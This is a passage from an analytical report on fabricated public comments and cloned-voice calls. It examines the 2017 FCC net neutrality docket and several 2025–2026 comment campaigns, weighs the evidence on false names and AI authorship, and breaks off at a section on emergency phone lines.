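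Few experiments have tested emergency call-takers at work, although hoax calls with synthetic voices make their judgement important. The nearest substitute is a laboratory study of 30 volunteers aged 20 to 36. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, played them real and cloned newsreaders. In half of the trials, the volunteers also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 66% with the digits and 68% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. But 19 of the 30 found it no harder to do both tasks than to listen alone, so the experiment did not reproduce the strain of an emergency call well.

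### Whether the personas vary as people do

Officials see the comments in a docket together, so messages that each pass as human might still look suspicious as a group, for instance if they all gave the same three reasons. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) cites research showing that text from language models varies less than text from people. In its own experiment, participants tried to tell real online discussions from generated ones. More text did not reliably help them, and at 16 posts their performance was close to guessing.

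These findings concern wording and realism. To test whether personas also reproduce the variety of public opinion, a researcher would have to compare their views and reasons with a survey, or a docket of genuine comments, on the same proposal. Weiss's comments roughly matched the balance of views in the comments GPT-2 had learned from, most of which opposed work requirements. But those training comments were about other states' plans, so the balance is not evidence of what people in Idaho thought.

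An opinion attack doesn't need an accurate balance of views. The solvent manufacturer wants 40,000 dry cleaners who all oppose the safety limit, but whose shops, worries and family histories vary enough to make them look independent. These experiments don't show whether a model can sustain that variety over thousands of messages. A capacity attack needs even less variety, since many real tenants have broken boilers in January.

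### From one message to thousands

An error rate that is modest in an experiment can do serious harm when false callers flood a channel. Gohsen and colleagues' volunteers caught 63% of the cloned voices and wrongly suspected 30% of the real ones. If staff on the invented helpline made the same errors and hung up on everyone they suspected, the queue would shrink, but in an hour with 140 real calls and 50 false ones they would cut off about 42 tenants and 32 false callers.

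Imperfect judgements can be more useful when an agency applies them to a whole docket rather than to single comments. If readers like Rathi and colleagues' students flagged 27% of comments in an ordinary month and 40% during a surge, the agency could estimate from their error rates that machines had written about half of the surge comments, though it could not tell which ones. This method fails when readers cannot tell machine comments from human ones at all. Weiss's readers flagged 31% of the bot's comments and 33% of the others, so collecting more of their judgements would not have revealed the attack.

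AI personas can also overwhelm staff without fooling them. An agency that knew half of its 20,000 comments were false would still have to find the 10,000 real ones. Looking at every comment once, for 13.5 seconds each, would take 75 hours. A call-taker who becomes suspicious after two minutes has already lost that time, and may still have to send an ambulance in case the call is real. Software can do some of the reading, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading language models now rival specialised detectors at recognising AI prose. But correctly identifying a comment as AI-written would not show whether its author was an invented dry cleaner or a real one who had asked a chatbot for help.

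## What investigators found in the 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the FCC, which regulates US communications, asked for comments on its plan to repeal the 2015 net neutrality rules. Those rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, over five times the previous record. New York's attorney general investigated for about four years and concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021) reported the office's final figures.

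| Source | Comments | Position on repeal | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for a broadband industry group | over 8.5 million | for | real people's, used without consent |
| One 19-year-old student in California | over 7.7 million | against | invented |
| Unidentified | over 1.6 million | against | unclear; many gave addresses outside the US |
| Everyone else | roughly 4 million | both | not counted as fake |

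When the comedian John Oliver urged viewers to defend the rules, so many real people responded that the FCC's website crashed, according to BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. The FCC blamed a denial-of-service attack, but its inspector general later found this was untrue.

### Two ways to invent a commenter

The industry's comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. It paid $4.2 million for them to lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. Under the plan, as Law & Crime describes it, nearly 80% of the comments would come from websites that offered a reward for personal details, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product. Next to the offer, visitors would see a request to join the campaign against net neutrality. Online advertisements would bring in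 the rest of the comments.

Nearly every firm made up the responses instead of collecting them from real people. The largest supplier, Fluent, provided about 4.8 million comments without asking anyone for consent, according to Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments From Stolen Identities*. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that two smaller firms, LCX and Lead ID, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, and that a middleman, Ifficient, passed on more than 840,000 responses from firms it had hired.

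LCX copied about 1.4 million of the 1.5 million names and addresses from records that a hacker had stolen and someone had posted online in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. It took most of the others from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. LCX had claimed that its advertisements persuaded all 1.5 million people. The comments filed under these copied names were all malattributed, as was one in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years before.

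The student used software to generate names, according to the Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems*. These commenters were very simple machine personas. Before anyone knew about the student, reporters had noticed nearly eight million copies of a single sentence supporting the rules, sent from addresses at FakeMailGenerator.com, a site that provides temporary email accounts. The names were plausible, but many of the streets did not exist in the cities given. These comments match the student's so closely in number and position that they are almost certainly the same ones.

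Neither operation faced many safeguards. The FCC accepted comments through a web form, through spreadsheets that anyone could fill with many names, and through a direct connection to its database. The direct connection required a digital key, which applicants could get by giving a first name, a last name and a working email address. Prechtel, a journalist who obtained records of the spreadsheet uploads, considered all three routes easy to abuse. In a letter to a congressman, FCC chairman Ajit Pai explained that the agency had never required commenters to verify their identity (FCC, 2018).

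### How the fabrication came to light

The first clue was a single, identically worded comment against the net neutrality rules, which had arrived 440,000 times by mid-May 2017 and made up almost 40% of the docket. The data scientist Jeffrey Fossett made this count and estimated that 97% of the remaining comments supported the rules (Pressman, 2017, *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*).

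Other senders varied their text only slightly. The data scientist Jeff Kao used clustering, which groups texts by similarity, and found 1.3 million comments that software had built from one template by swapping words and phrases. They shared a grammatical mistake, "a exploitation". A template with ten gaps and three phrases for each gap yields 59,049 different comments, but all of them make the same points in the same order. Such search-and-replace methods produced the vast majority of the comments, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020).

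Shared wording shows that comments have a common author, but honest form-letter campaigns also produce such comments. Proving fabrication required asking the people named whether they had submitted them. Reporters telephoned some of these people in May 2017, and more than two dozen then signed an open letter disowning their comments. That November the attorney general opened a website where people could search the docket for their names and report misuse (Pullen, 2017).

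Suspicious email addresses were a less reliable sign of fake comments, because a couple may share an address and a stolen identity can include a real one. The Pew Research Center (2017) found that 57% of the comments used either a temporary email address or one that appeared more than once. Pew concluded that it was often hard to tell whether a given comment was genuine.

Two news organisations learned more by combining the public docket with records of who had uploaded what. Gizmodo analysed logs of the direct connection, which a reporter had obtained by suing two agencies. The logs recorded when each key was in use, but not the comments themselves. Gizmodo's reporters searched for the comments of 14 people who had disowned them and found 12. All 12 had arrived while CQ Roll Call, a Washington publisher that also sold campaigning software to lobbyists, was uploading with its key. The time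 of each comment usually matched a logged upload to within a fraction of a second.

The close match in timing is weak evidence by itself. CQ Roll Call had told the FCC that it wanted to deliver 250,000 comments a day, or about three a second, and at that rate any comment filed during an upload would fall within a second of one of its own. The match is persuasive because the 12 comments also had the same text. It identifies the company that delivered the comments, but not the one that fabricated the consent. CQ Roll Call's technology chief said the company checked email addresses and removed questionable submissions before sending the comments.

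BuzzFeed News found stronger evidence in 1.9 million comments that Media Bridge, a political consultancy, had uploaded in bulk. Its reporters checked large samples of the email addresses against known data breaches and found 94% in a single breach, of the company Modern Business Solutions. No more than half of any other large uploader's comments matched that breach. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign that the commenters were real, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere.

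This answer could explain the matching email addresses, but in spot checks the names and street addresses also matched the stolen file, including one address with underscores in place of spaces. A "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, appeared in both the file and the comments. Almost all of the other 6% used names from about 100,000 comments in a 2016 docket on cable boxes, and 99.9% of the names and addresses on those earlier comments appeared again in 2017. No campaign could have found and persuaded nearly all of those people a second time. Media Bridge, which had hired LCX to find the commenters, denied any fraud and said it had filed openly under its own name.

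Unlike reporters, the attorney general's office had the power to subpoena records. The FCC refused to give it the logs in December 2017, arguing that a state had no authority to investigate federal rulemaking and that disclosure would invade commenters' privacy. The office obtained them anyway, probably from the FCC's inspector general. According to the introduction to its final report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, the office subpoenaed 14 organisations in October 2018 and eventually collected tens of thousands of emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, along with data files containing hundreds of millions of records. Investigators could then compare the consent that firms had sold with what the firms had done to get it, and trace the payments back to the industry group.

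The investigation took until May 2021, more than three years after the FCC had voted. In December 2018, the attorney general at the time estimated that up to 9.53 million identities had been stolen, according to Fortune (2018). That was about a million more than the final count of comments in real people's names. Even with subpoenas, the office never found out who had sent the remaining 1.6 million comments.

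Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators caught the attack because it was relatively crude. The Technology Policy Institute expected the next campaigns to look like unique letters. They were right about the wording, but a language model would not have changed the invoices or the underscores in a stolen address. If these firms had used one, the fabrication would probably have been harder to notice but not much harder to prove, at least where it involved real names. Langsam's family could object to even a well-written comment in a dead man's name, whereas the people the student made up had no one to object for them.

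### Forty-nine cents a comment

The industry group paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. Much of that presumably went to the chain of firms in between, since copying a name from a stolen file costs almost nothing. Another account puts the industry's spending at over $8 million, or at least 94 cents per comment, but $4.2 million is the amount the attorney general tied to the comments.

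Writing the comments was a trivial part of the cost. At the prices assumed earlier, a language model could write 200 words for about a third of a cent, but the firms were already filling the docket from a few templates for less. Their clients were paying for people's agreement, and AI doesn't make that cheaper to get honestly. For a firm like LCX, the advantage of AI would have been more varied comments.

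Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, the first three firms to settle, had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. The attorney general's office found fraud in nearly all the lead generators' other campaigns it examined, totaling more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. LCX alone supplied made-up responses for about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling. Walker (2021), in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, pointed out that the practice is decades old and called it a business model.

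Two such campaigns, both aimed at state lawmakers, came under suspicion in different ways. In February 2018 Gary Simrill, the majority leader of South Carolina's House of Representatives, received a form letter about an energy merger from a close friend. Simrill found this odd, called the friend and learned that someone had used the friend's name. In Texas, lawmakers received more than 17,000 letters in favour of subsidies for private schooling. LCX's records showed people signing as often at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon, and 11 residents of one small town apparently signed through internet addresses that belonged to a Major League Baseball company in New York. A district attorney investigated the Texas letters for a year and a half and closed the case without public findings.

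In New York, Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000, and all three had to reform how they ran future campaigns. Two years later, LCX and its principals agreed to pay $500,000, a fifth of it to the San Diego district attorney. Ifficient agreed to pay $85,000, part of it to Colorado, and Lead ID $30,000. The payments total about $5 million, a little more than the industry had spent on the comments. Lead ID's share comes to two cents for each net neutrality response it invented, not counting its half a million responses in other campaigns.

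The companies that funded the comments paid no penalties. The attorney general found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. The way they bought the comments made such knowledge unlikely. In LCX's case, Broadband for America hired a consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired LCX, and each could say that it had relied on the next one's assurances. The office still criticised the organisers for ignoring several warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* lists the office's recommendations, which included strengthening laws against unauthorised comments and requiring agencies and legislatures to hold advocacy groups more accountable for what their vendors submit, making it harder for clients to benefit from not knowing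 whether people had consented.

### Whether the fakes changed the decision

The FCC adopted its net neutrality rules in 2015 by three votes to two, with the Democratic commissioners in favour, and repealed them on 14 December 2017 by the same margin, with the Republicans in favour. This suggests that the 2016 presidential election influenced the outcome far more than the docket did.

The campaign's organisers seem to have expected repeal already and wanted to make it easier to defend. In industry emails from March 2017, before the FCC had opened the docket, they wrote that the comments would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments".

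Pai maintained that false names had not affected the decision because the commission did not count comments or weigh them by who sent them. In the final order, the commission rejected calls for a delay, stating that it had not relied on the comments in question, Gulf Times reported. Pai had an obvious interest in making this claim, but Mignon Clyburn, who opposed the repeal, complained that the order did not cite a single consumer comment, which supports his account. Stanford RegLab has since published nearly 24 million comments from the proceeding with a record of which ones the order cited, so researchers can check the claim.

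Fake comments against repeal outnumbered those for it by about 800,000, so a simple count would not have helped the industry much. Kao estimated that 99.7% of the comments that seemed to be individually written were in favor of keeping the rules, but the commission repealed them.

Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a campaign group that had opposed repeal, argued in ProMarket (2021) that this view is too narrow. Agency experts who say that mass comments don't sway them are, in Feld's view, like doctors who say that drug companies' gifts don't affect their prescriptions. Political appointees and members of Congress do care what is popular, and Congress can overturn a rule. Feld also objected to the word "malattributed" as too mild for fraud. Officials who insist that mass comments never matter also make it harder to prosecute people who forge them, because federal laws against false statements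 apply only to material statements, meaning those capable of influencing the decision. A report for the Administrative Conference had questioned whether forged comments met that test.

Feld is right that a docket can have influence outside the agency. The industry's campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, which would have been pointless if only the FCC's lawyers mattered. But the fakes probably did not decide the vote. The attorney general established that the letters were sent, not that they changed any legislator's mind. The doctors' comparison gives a reason to distrust officials' accounts, but it doesn't show that they were wrong in this case.

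The fake comments made the genuine ones easier to dismiss. In 2018 Pai cited the nearly eight million comments from FakeMailGenerator.com when he attacked what he called overheated rhetoric about net neutrality. If the student submitted those comments, an attempt to exaggerate support for the rules had given their chief opponent a reason to doubt that support. Simrill noticed a similar effect in South Carolina, where emails from real constituents now raised the question of whether they were "fake advocacy".

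The people whose names the firms used could do little about it. Sarah Reeves of Oregon, who supported net neutrality, found comments against it under her own name and that of her mother, who had died more than a year earlier. She and her sister tried to have the comment in their mother's name removed, but the FCC had no procedure for that. It invited people who complained to file another statement in the same docket.

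## What is known about recent comment campaigns linked to AI or false names

No published investigation of the 2025 and 2026 campaigns has gone as deep as the New York attorney general's investigation of the 2017 comments, which had access to bank records. Most of what is known about the recent campaigns comes from journalists, quick checks by the agencies, and groups that wanted the opposite decision to the one the campaigns sought. Press reports have described several of these campaigns as AI floods, usually with little evidence.

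### The South Coast air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged fees on gas models. Staff expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On 6 June 2025 the district's board rejected them by seven votes to five.

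Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an item on its agenda usually attracts a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for organising comment campaigns. The Los Angeles Times traced them to CiviClick through public records requests, and GovTech reprinted its report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

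Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the district itself had drafted. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Neither oddity proves much, because software that sends messages on other people's behalf may well use its own address, and a careless human could have thanked the wrong official.

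The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker still. CiviClick has called itself the "first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and its website offers AI help with writing individual letters instead of form letters. The Los Angeles Times took this as a sign that AI had played a part, but acknowledged that it did not know how. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told the newspaper and Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them. CiviClick has an interest in denying that it used AI, but nobody has published evidence against its denial.

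### What five replies can establish

The district's cybersecurity team wrote to 172 of the people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent the message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three of the five people who answered (60%) denied writing the emails, but five answers are too few to show that most of the 20,000 emails were forged. If the five were picked at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all the people named who would deny writing runs from about 15% to 95%, or from about 3,000 to 19,000 false emails. If only 15% would deny it, five people would include at least three deniers about one time in 40. If 95% would deny it, five people would include three or fewer deniers about as rarely.

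Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the five who replied as a random sample of everyone named, although they chose to reply. A person who is angry at the misuse of their name has more reason to reply than one who sent the email and forgot about it. On the other hand, an invented person cannot reply, and many real people would delete an unexpected message from a government cybersecurity team. Without assumptions about the 167 who didn't reply, the share of false emails among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

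The district would need about 100 replies to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. At the same response rate, it would have to write to more than 3,000 people, and it would still know nothing about those who didn't reply. It would probably learn more by telephoning a few hundred people chosen at random and calling back those who didn't pick up.

The three denials indicate that at least three of the comments were misattributed, unless those people had forgotten sending them. The district said it had too few replies to judge the whole batch.

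### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, said the platform had "made the ultimate difference" in a sponsored article, a form of advertising, in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*. He gave the Los Angeles Times a more modest account, describing the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

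Two board members, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, explained their opposition to the rules ten days after the vote, in Orange County Board of Supervisors District 1's *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025). They objected that the rules would cost $7 billion and cut emissions by less than 1.8%. They cited the people who had spoken at the meeting, several mayors and the major business groups, but not the emails. They also wrote that they had known from the start that their constituents were against the rules and had spent months rallying opposition, so the emails are very unlikely to have changed their minds.

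Other members' reasons are harder to interpret. Evan George of UCLA's environmental law centre, who watched the meeting, recalled in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* that many members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Rodriguez said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Members might have used the same words whether they had been reading emails or talking to neighbours.

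The board also faced pressure unrelated to CiviClick. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and in the weeks before the vote a US attorney threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Southern California Gas and its allies had been urging mayors to object. Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. The emails may have swayed two wavering members, but no member has said so.

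In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Takemura reported in March that neither had opened a formal investigation. Twenty-two state and local officials signed a letter asking for one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. The letter also went to three more district attorneys and covered a second campaign, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

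### Advocacy software and impersonation

Campaign groups have long used companies like CiviClick, whose business is legitimate. Typically, a client supplies a cause and a draft message, and the company contacts people who might agree. Those who agree enter their details in a form, and the software sends the message to the right officials in their names. AI can reword the draft so that no two officials receive the same letter. Sending a message in someone's name is impersonation only if that person has not approved it, whether or not AI was used.

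The industry argues that its tools make it easier for real people to be heard. Klink said CiviClick had informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to write to the board. Clevinger said the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates, and called the work "grueling". If each participant sent one email, about one person in 25 took part, which seems possible for a campaign about household bills. The argument also has some merit for people with little time or confidence in writing. For example, a British service uses AI to send objections to every housing project under review on behalf of real residents who have asked for this, though it may annoy planners.

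This defence depends on people having consented, and CiviClick's sales pitch gives some reason to check that they did. Klink recalled the company promising him specific numbers and saying "these are the results that we guarantee". In the net neutrality campaign, lead generators also took orders for large numbers of supporters, and most of them invented the supporters. The guarantee is not evidence that CiviClick did the same, but a company that promises a total has an incentive to count doubtful agreements, such as a box that someone ticked years earlier for another cause. A platform like this could record when each person agreed, from what internet address and to what wording. An independent check of a few hundred such records would give better evidence of consent than the district's survey could.

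CiviClick had already faced questions in North Carolina over mass emails supporting a proposed gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to the constituents who had apparently sent the emails, and those people said they hadn't sent them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. E&E News reported this in 2025, according to Takemura. The commissioners discovered the problem by replying, much as Gary Simrill had in South Carolina. It is not known how many of the pipeline emails were false or whether AI wrote any of them.

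The Bay Area campaign used a rival platform, Speak4, which also advertises its use of AI. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the business group Bay Area Council, used Speak4 to email board members of the region's air district about pollution rules. In the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’*, residents denied sending emails that carried their names. The newspaper confirmed at least ten such cases, according to CleanTechnica. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called it "an invasion of privacy".

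Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, later reported that the software company sent at least 85 of the letters. Ten people disowned theirs, but some of the other 75 may have approved every word. The company's use of AI also does not show that AI wrote the letters it delivered.

The Bay Area case is the only recent campaign with a known payer. Green reports that the Bay Area Council paid the software company. Lobbying records show that Chevron, a council member, gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. This is poor evidence that Chevron paid for the false emails, because they dated from 2025 and the Chronicle had exposed them in March 2026, before that payment, although the headline suggests a link. The council did not say what the money was for, but it may have supported the council's continuing opposition to the district's rules.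 In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule on gas water heaters by a year. Green writes that regulators had taken note of local opposition, which doesn't show how much weight they gave to the emails.

California's 2019 Bot Act fits these cases badly. It requires automated online accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people on political or commercial matters, and it doesn't mention AI. Its political provision covers attempts to influence "a vote in an election", and an air board's vote isn't an election. Software that sends an email under a resident's name also may not count as an automated account under the law. Someone used Clewis's name, and a notice that a bot had sent the email would not have put that right.

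State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a newer bill, SB 1159, in February 2026. It would specify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws, so agencies could ignore what they submit. Agencies would first have to identify which emails came from machine personas, and a resident who asks a chatbot for help would still be a member of the public.

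### Twelve thousand letters about retirement savings

On 31 March 2026 the US Labor Department proposed a rule that would protect employers who offer riskier assets, such as private equity and cryptocurrency, in workers' retirement plans, provided the employers followed a set process. Three members of Congress objected that this would strip savers of long-held protections (Scott, Sanders and Warren, 2026, *Comments on Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*). According to ProPublica, the rule would make it far harder for workers to sue.

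That August, Bloomberg published an investigation of nearly 12,000 comments in favour of the rule. The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch* gives many of its findings. These comments made up the vast majority of the support for the rule. They followed five templates, with the same punctuation and line breaks. All of them arrived between 29 April and 5 May, and they gave no email address, city or state. About 30,000 comments against the rule arrived throughout the nine-week comment period, in varied wording and usually with contact details.

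Some of the supportive comments used the names of dead people. One from May used the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Her son said its language was "nothing she would ever have used". Another used the name of Lyngrid Rawlings, an educator and US Foreign Service officer who had died in 2024. Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of the people named and found five cases in which the person or their relatives said the person had not submitted the comment, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026).

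As in Los Angeles, five cases are too few to support a percentage. The sample also wasn't random, because Bloomberg's reporters looked for people with unusual names, who were easier to trace in public records. But a death record is much stronger evidence than a denial, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The missing contact details are more suspicious than the repeated wording, because a group that had recruited 12,000 supporters online would normally have their email addresses.

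Nothing in these comments suggests that AI was used. A language model could have written a different letter for every supporter, but the sender used only five. The method was the same as in the 2017 docket, though the letters varied less than the template Jeff Kao analysed there. The sender remains unknown. Bloomberg asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that supported the rule, and none said they knew who was responsible.

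The department told Bloomberg that it considers the substance of a comment, not who wrote it or how many people made the same point. This fairly describes the law on rulemaking, and it may explain why the department showed little interest in who sent the comments. The department had taken a firmer position after an earlier case of false comments, when a spokesperson told PLANADVISER, a trade publication, that it removed fraudulent comments reported to it and that false statements to the government could bring criminal penalties.

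### Washington State's sign-in count

The Washington State legislature lets people sign in online for or against a bill before a committee hearing. They give their name, address and contact details, and may add written testimony. The system is meant to count the two sides, and legislators see the totals, so it is more exposed to an opinion attack than a federal docket.

In February 2026 lawmakers considered Senate Bill 6346, which proposed a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. Opponents signed in 61,359 times while the bill was in the Senate and 115,028 times after it reached the House, according to the radio station KVI. The previous record was about 40,000. Many people may have signed in at both stages, so adding the two figures could overstate the number of opponents.

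Some of the names were certainly false. Senator Victoria Hunt, who co-sponsored the bill, and former congressman Derek Kilmer were both listed as opposing it. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that someone entered the name of Adam Glickman, a union leader, at 4:32 a.m. Invest in Washington Now, which campaigns for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false entries. Nearly 200 people contacted the House committee's chair, April Berg, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*.

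These names were a strange choice for anyone trying to exaggerate the opposition unnoticed, since a co-sponsor of the bill was bound to object. The culprit may have been a prankster, or someone trying to embarrass the tax's supporters or discredit the count. It may also be that software took the names from a list that nobody had read. It isn't possible to tell from the names alone which explanation is right.

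Public discussion soon mixed the false names with duplicate names, which are a different problem. Invest in Washington Now counted more than 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing, and Berg said an initial review had found over 19,000, the Everett Post reported. In a statement, Washington House Democrats (2026) then referred to "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data". A duplicate can be innocent, since two people may share a name or one person may sign in twice because the first attempt seemed to fail. Invest in Washington Now conceded that some names were common, but said others appeared 50 or even 100 times, which is much harder to explain.

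A blogger who downloaded 123,289 of the sign-in records argued that fraud could not explain the result. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) found about 2,800 names among the opponents that appeared only at night, and 807 among the supporters that appeared only in one five-hour period before dawn on 20 February. Removing these names left about 90,400 opponents and 9,100 supporters.

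The blogger considered the supporters' overnight entries especially suspicious because only 13.6% of those names also appeared by day, while random draws from the full list of supporters produced an overlap of about 86%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the names on the full list had arrived by day and any random draw from it would show a large overlap. If real people each signed in once, some by day and some by night, their names would overlap very little. The overnight burst is still odd and needs an explanation, since nearly 190 entries an hour arrived while most of the state was asleep.

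The blogger's main conclusion is more secure, though it assumes that most of the names entered during the day were real. For the two sides to be equal, more than 80,000 of the remaining opponents' names would have to be false, and nobody has produced evidence of fraud on that scale. The false entries cast much less doubt on which side had more people than on the exact total.

Wilson (2026) wrote in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system, but evidence for this is lacking. According to GeekWire, Invest in Washington Now pointed to entries that arrived within seconds of each other as a possible sign of automation. A simple script can fill in a form, however, and a language model would have been of little use because a sign-in requires no writing. Republican senators replied that the website blocks bots,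 and some of their followers wrote online, "I'm not a bot. I signed in CON", according to the Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*. The House's Chief Clerk began an investigation. The Senate had passed the bill by 27 votes to 22 within days of its own hearing, despite the record opposition.

### The Ohio solar farm

False names can matter in much smaller numbers. Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. Before a hearing in January 2026, its vice president, Doug Herling, read the public comments and found at least 34 from people who seemed to have given a false name or falsely claimed to live in the county. All 34 opposed the project, including one that said "real people" who lived there did not want it.

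Herling had an obvious interest in discrediting these comments, but a reporter checked them independently for Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026). The reporter looked up all 34 names in voter records and a telephone directory and could match only one to its stated town. An email to that person, whose surname was Smith, bounced. Such records omit some people, especially renters and nonvoters, but they would not normally omit 33 out of 34. The reporter also found seven newer comments that looked suspicious.

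Herling also argued that the public supported the farm. With the false, anonymous and duplicate comments removed, more than 78% of commenters were in favour. That figure may be misleading, because some anonymous opponents may be real neighbours who want to avoid a quarrel. Support was also lower closer to the site, at 58% within the county and 44% in the three townships where the panels would stand.

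The Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit in March. According to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*, the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but held that there was substantial opposition without them. The county and all three townships had formally objected, which was better evidence of opposition than the comments in the docket. One township had been neutral until December, when a trustee changed sides and the township voted two to one against the farm. Herling testified that opponents had exaggerated local hostility for months to win over officials like the trustees. If so, the false comments may have been part of a campaign that worked mainly through the townships, although no one has shown that the comments influenced the trustee who changed sides.

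The Ohio comments show no sign of AI, and 41 comments are too few to count as a flood. By August 2026, Ohio's regulators had done little about fake comments, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### The cases compared

| Case | Volume | Evidence of false names | Evidence that AI wrote the messages | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | over 20,000 emails, where a handful is usual | three people denied writing | none; the company denies it | not disclosed |
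| North Carolina | mass emails, number unknown | constituents of two commissioners denied writing | none | unknown |
| Bay Area | at least 85 emails | at least ten people denied writing | none; the platform advertises AI | Bay Area Council |
| Retirement rule | nearly 12,000 comments in a week | five cases, some involving dead people | none; five templates | unknown |
| Washington State | 115,028 House sign-ins against the bill, previous record about 40,000 | over 100 people, by a campaign group's count | none; no writing needed | unknown |
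| Ohio | 41 suspicious comments | 33 of 34 names missing from public records | none | unknown |

False names turned up in every case, but fewer than 200 have been confirmed among well over 100,000 submissions. In the two California cases, press reports of AI use trace back to the platforms' own advertising. The platforms call themselves AI-powered to attract clients, which doesn't show how any particular email was written.

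These cases are weak evidence of how common it is for a campaign to send varied, machine-written letters under invented names, because that kind of campaign would be the least likely to appear in the table. In five of the six cases, the sender used the names of real people, so those people or their families could object. In Ohio the names were apparently invented, and they were discovered because a company with a $98 million project at stake read the docket closely.

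Journalists usually can't obtain the records that would show who paid. Klink did not answer questions about who had funded the South Coast emails. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of Southern California Gas. That connection does not show that Sempra paid, and Klink also runs his own firm. Prosecutors could subpoena the contracts and invoices if they opened the investigation that the 22 California officials have asked for.

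## What incident reports on phone and emergency lines show

A caller is much harder to identify afterwards than the signatory of a false comment. The comment stays in its docket, where a reporter can look up the signatory months later, but a call leaves only its duration, a phone number that the caller may have forged, and sometimes a recording.

### How calls block a line

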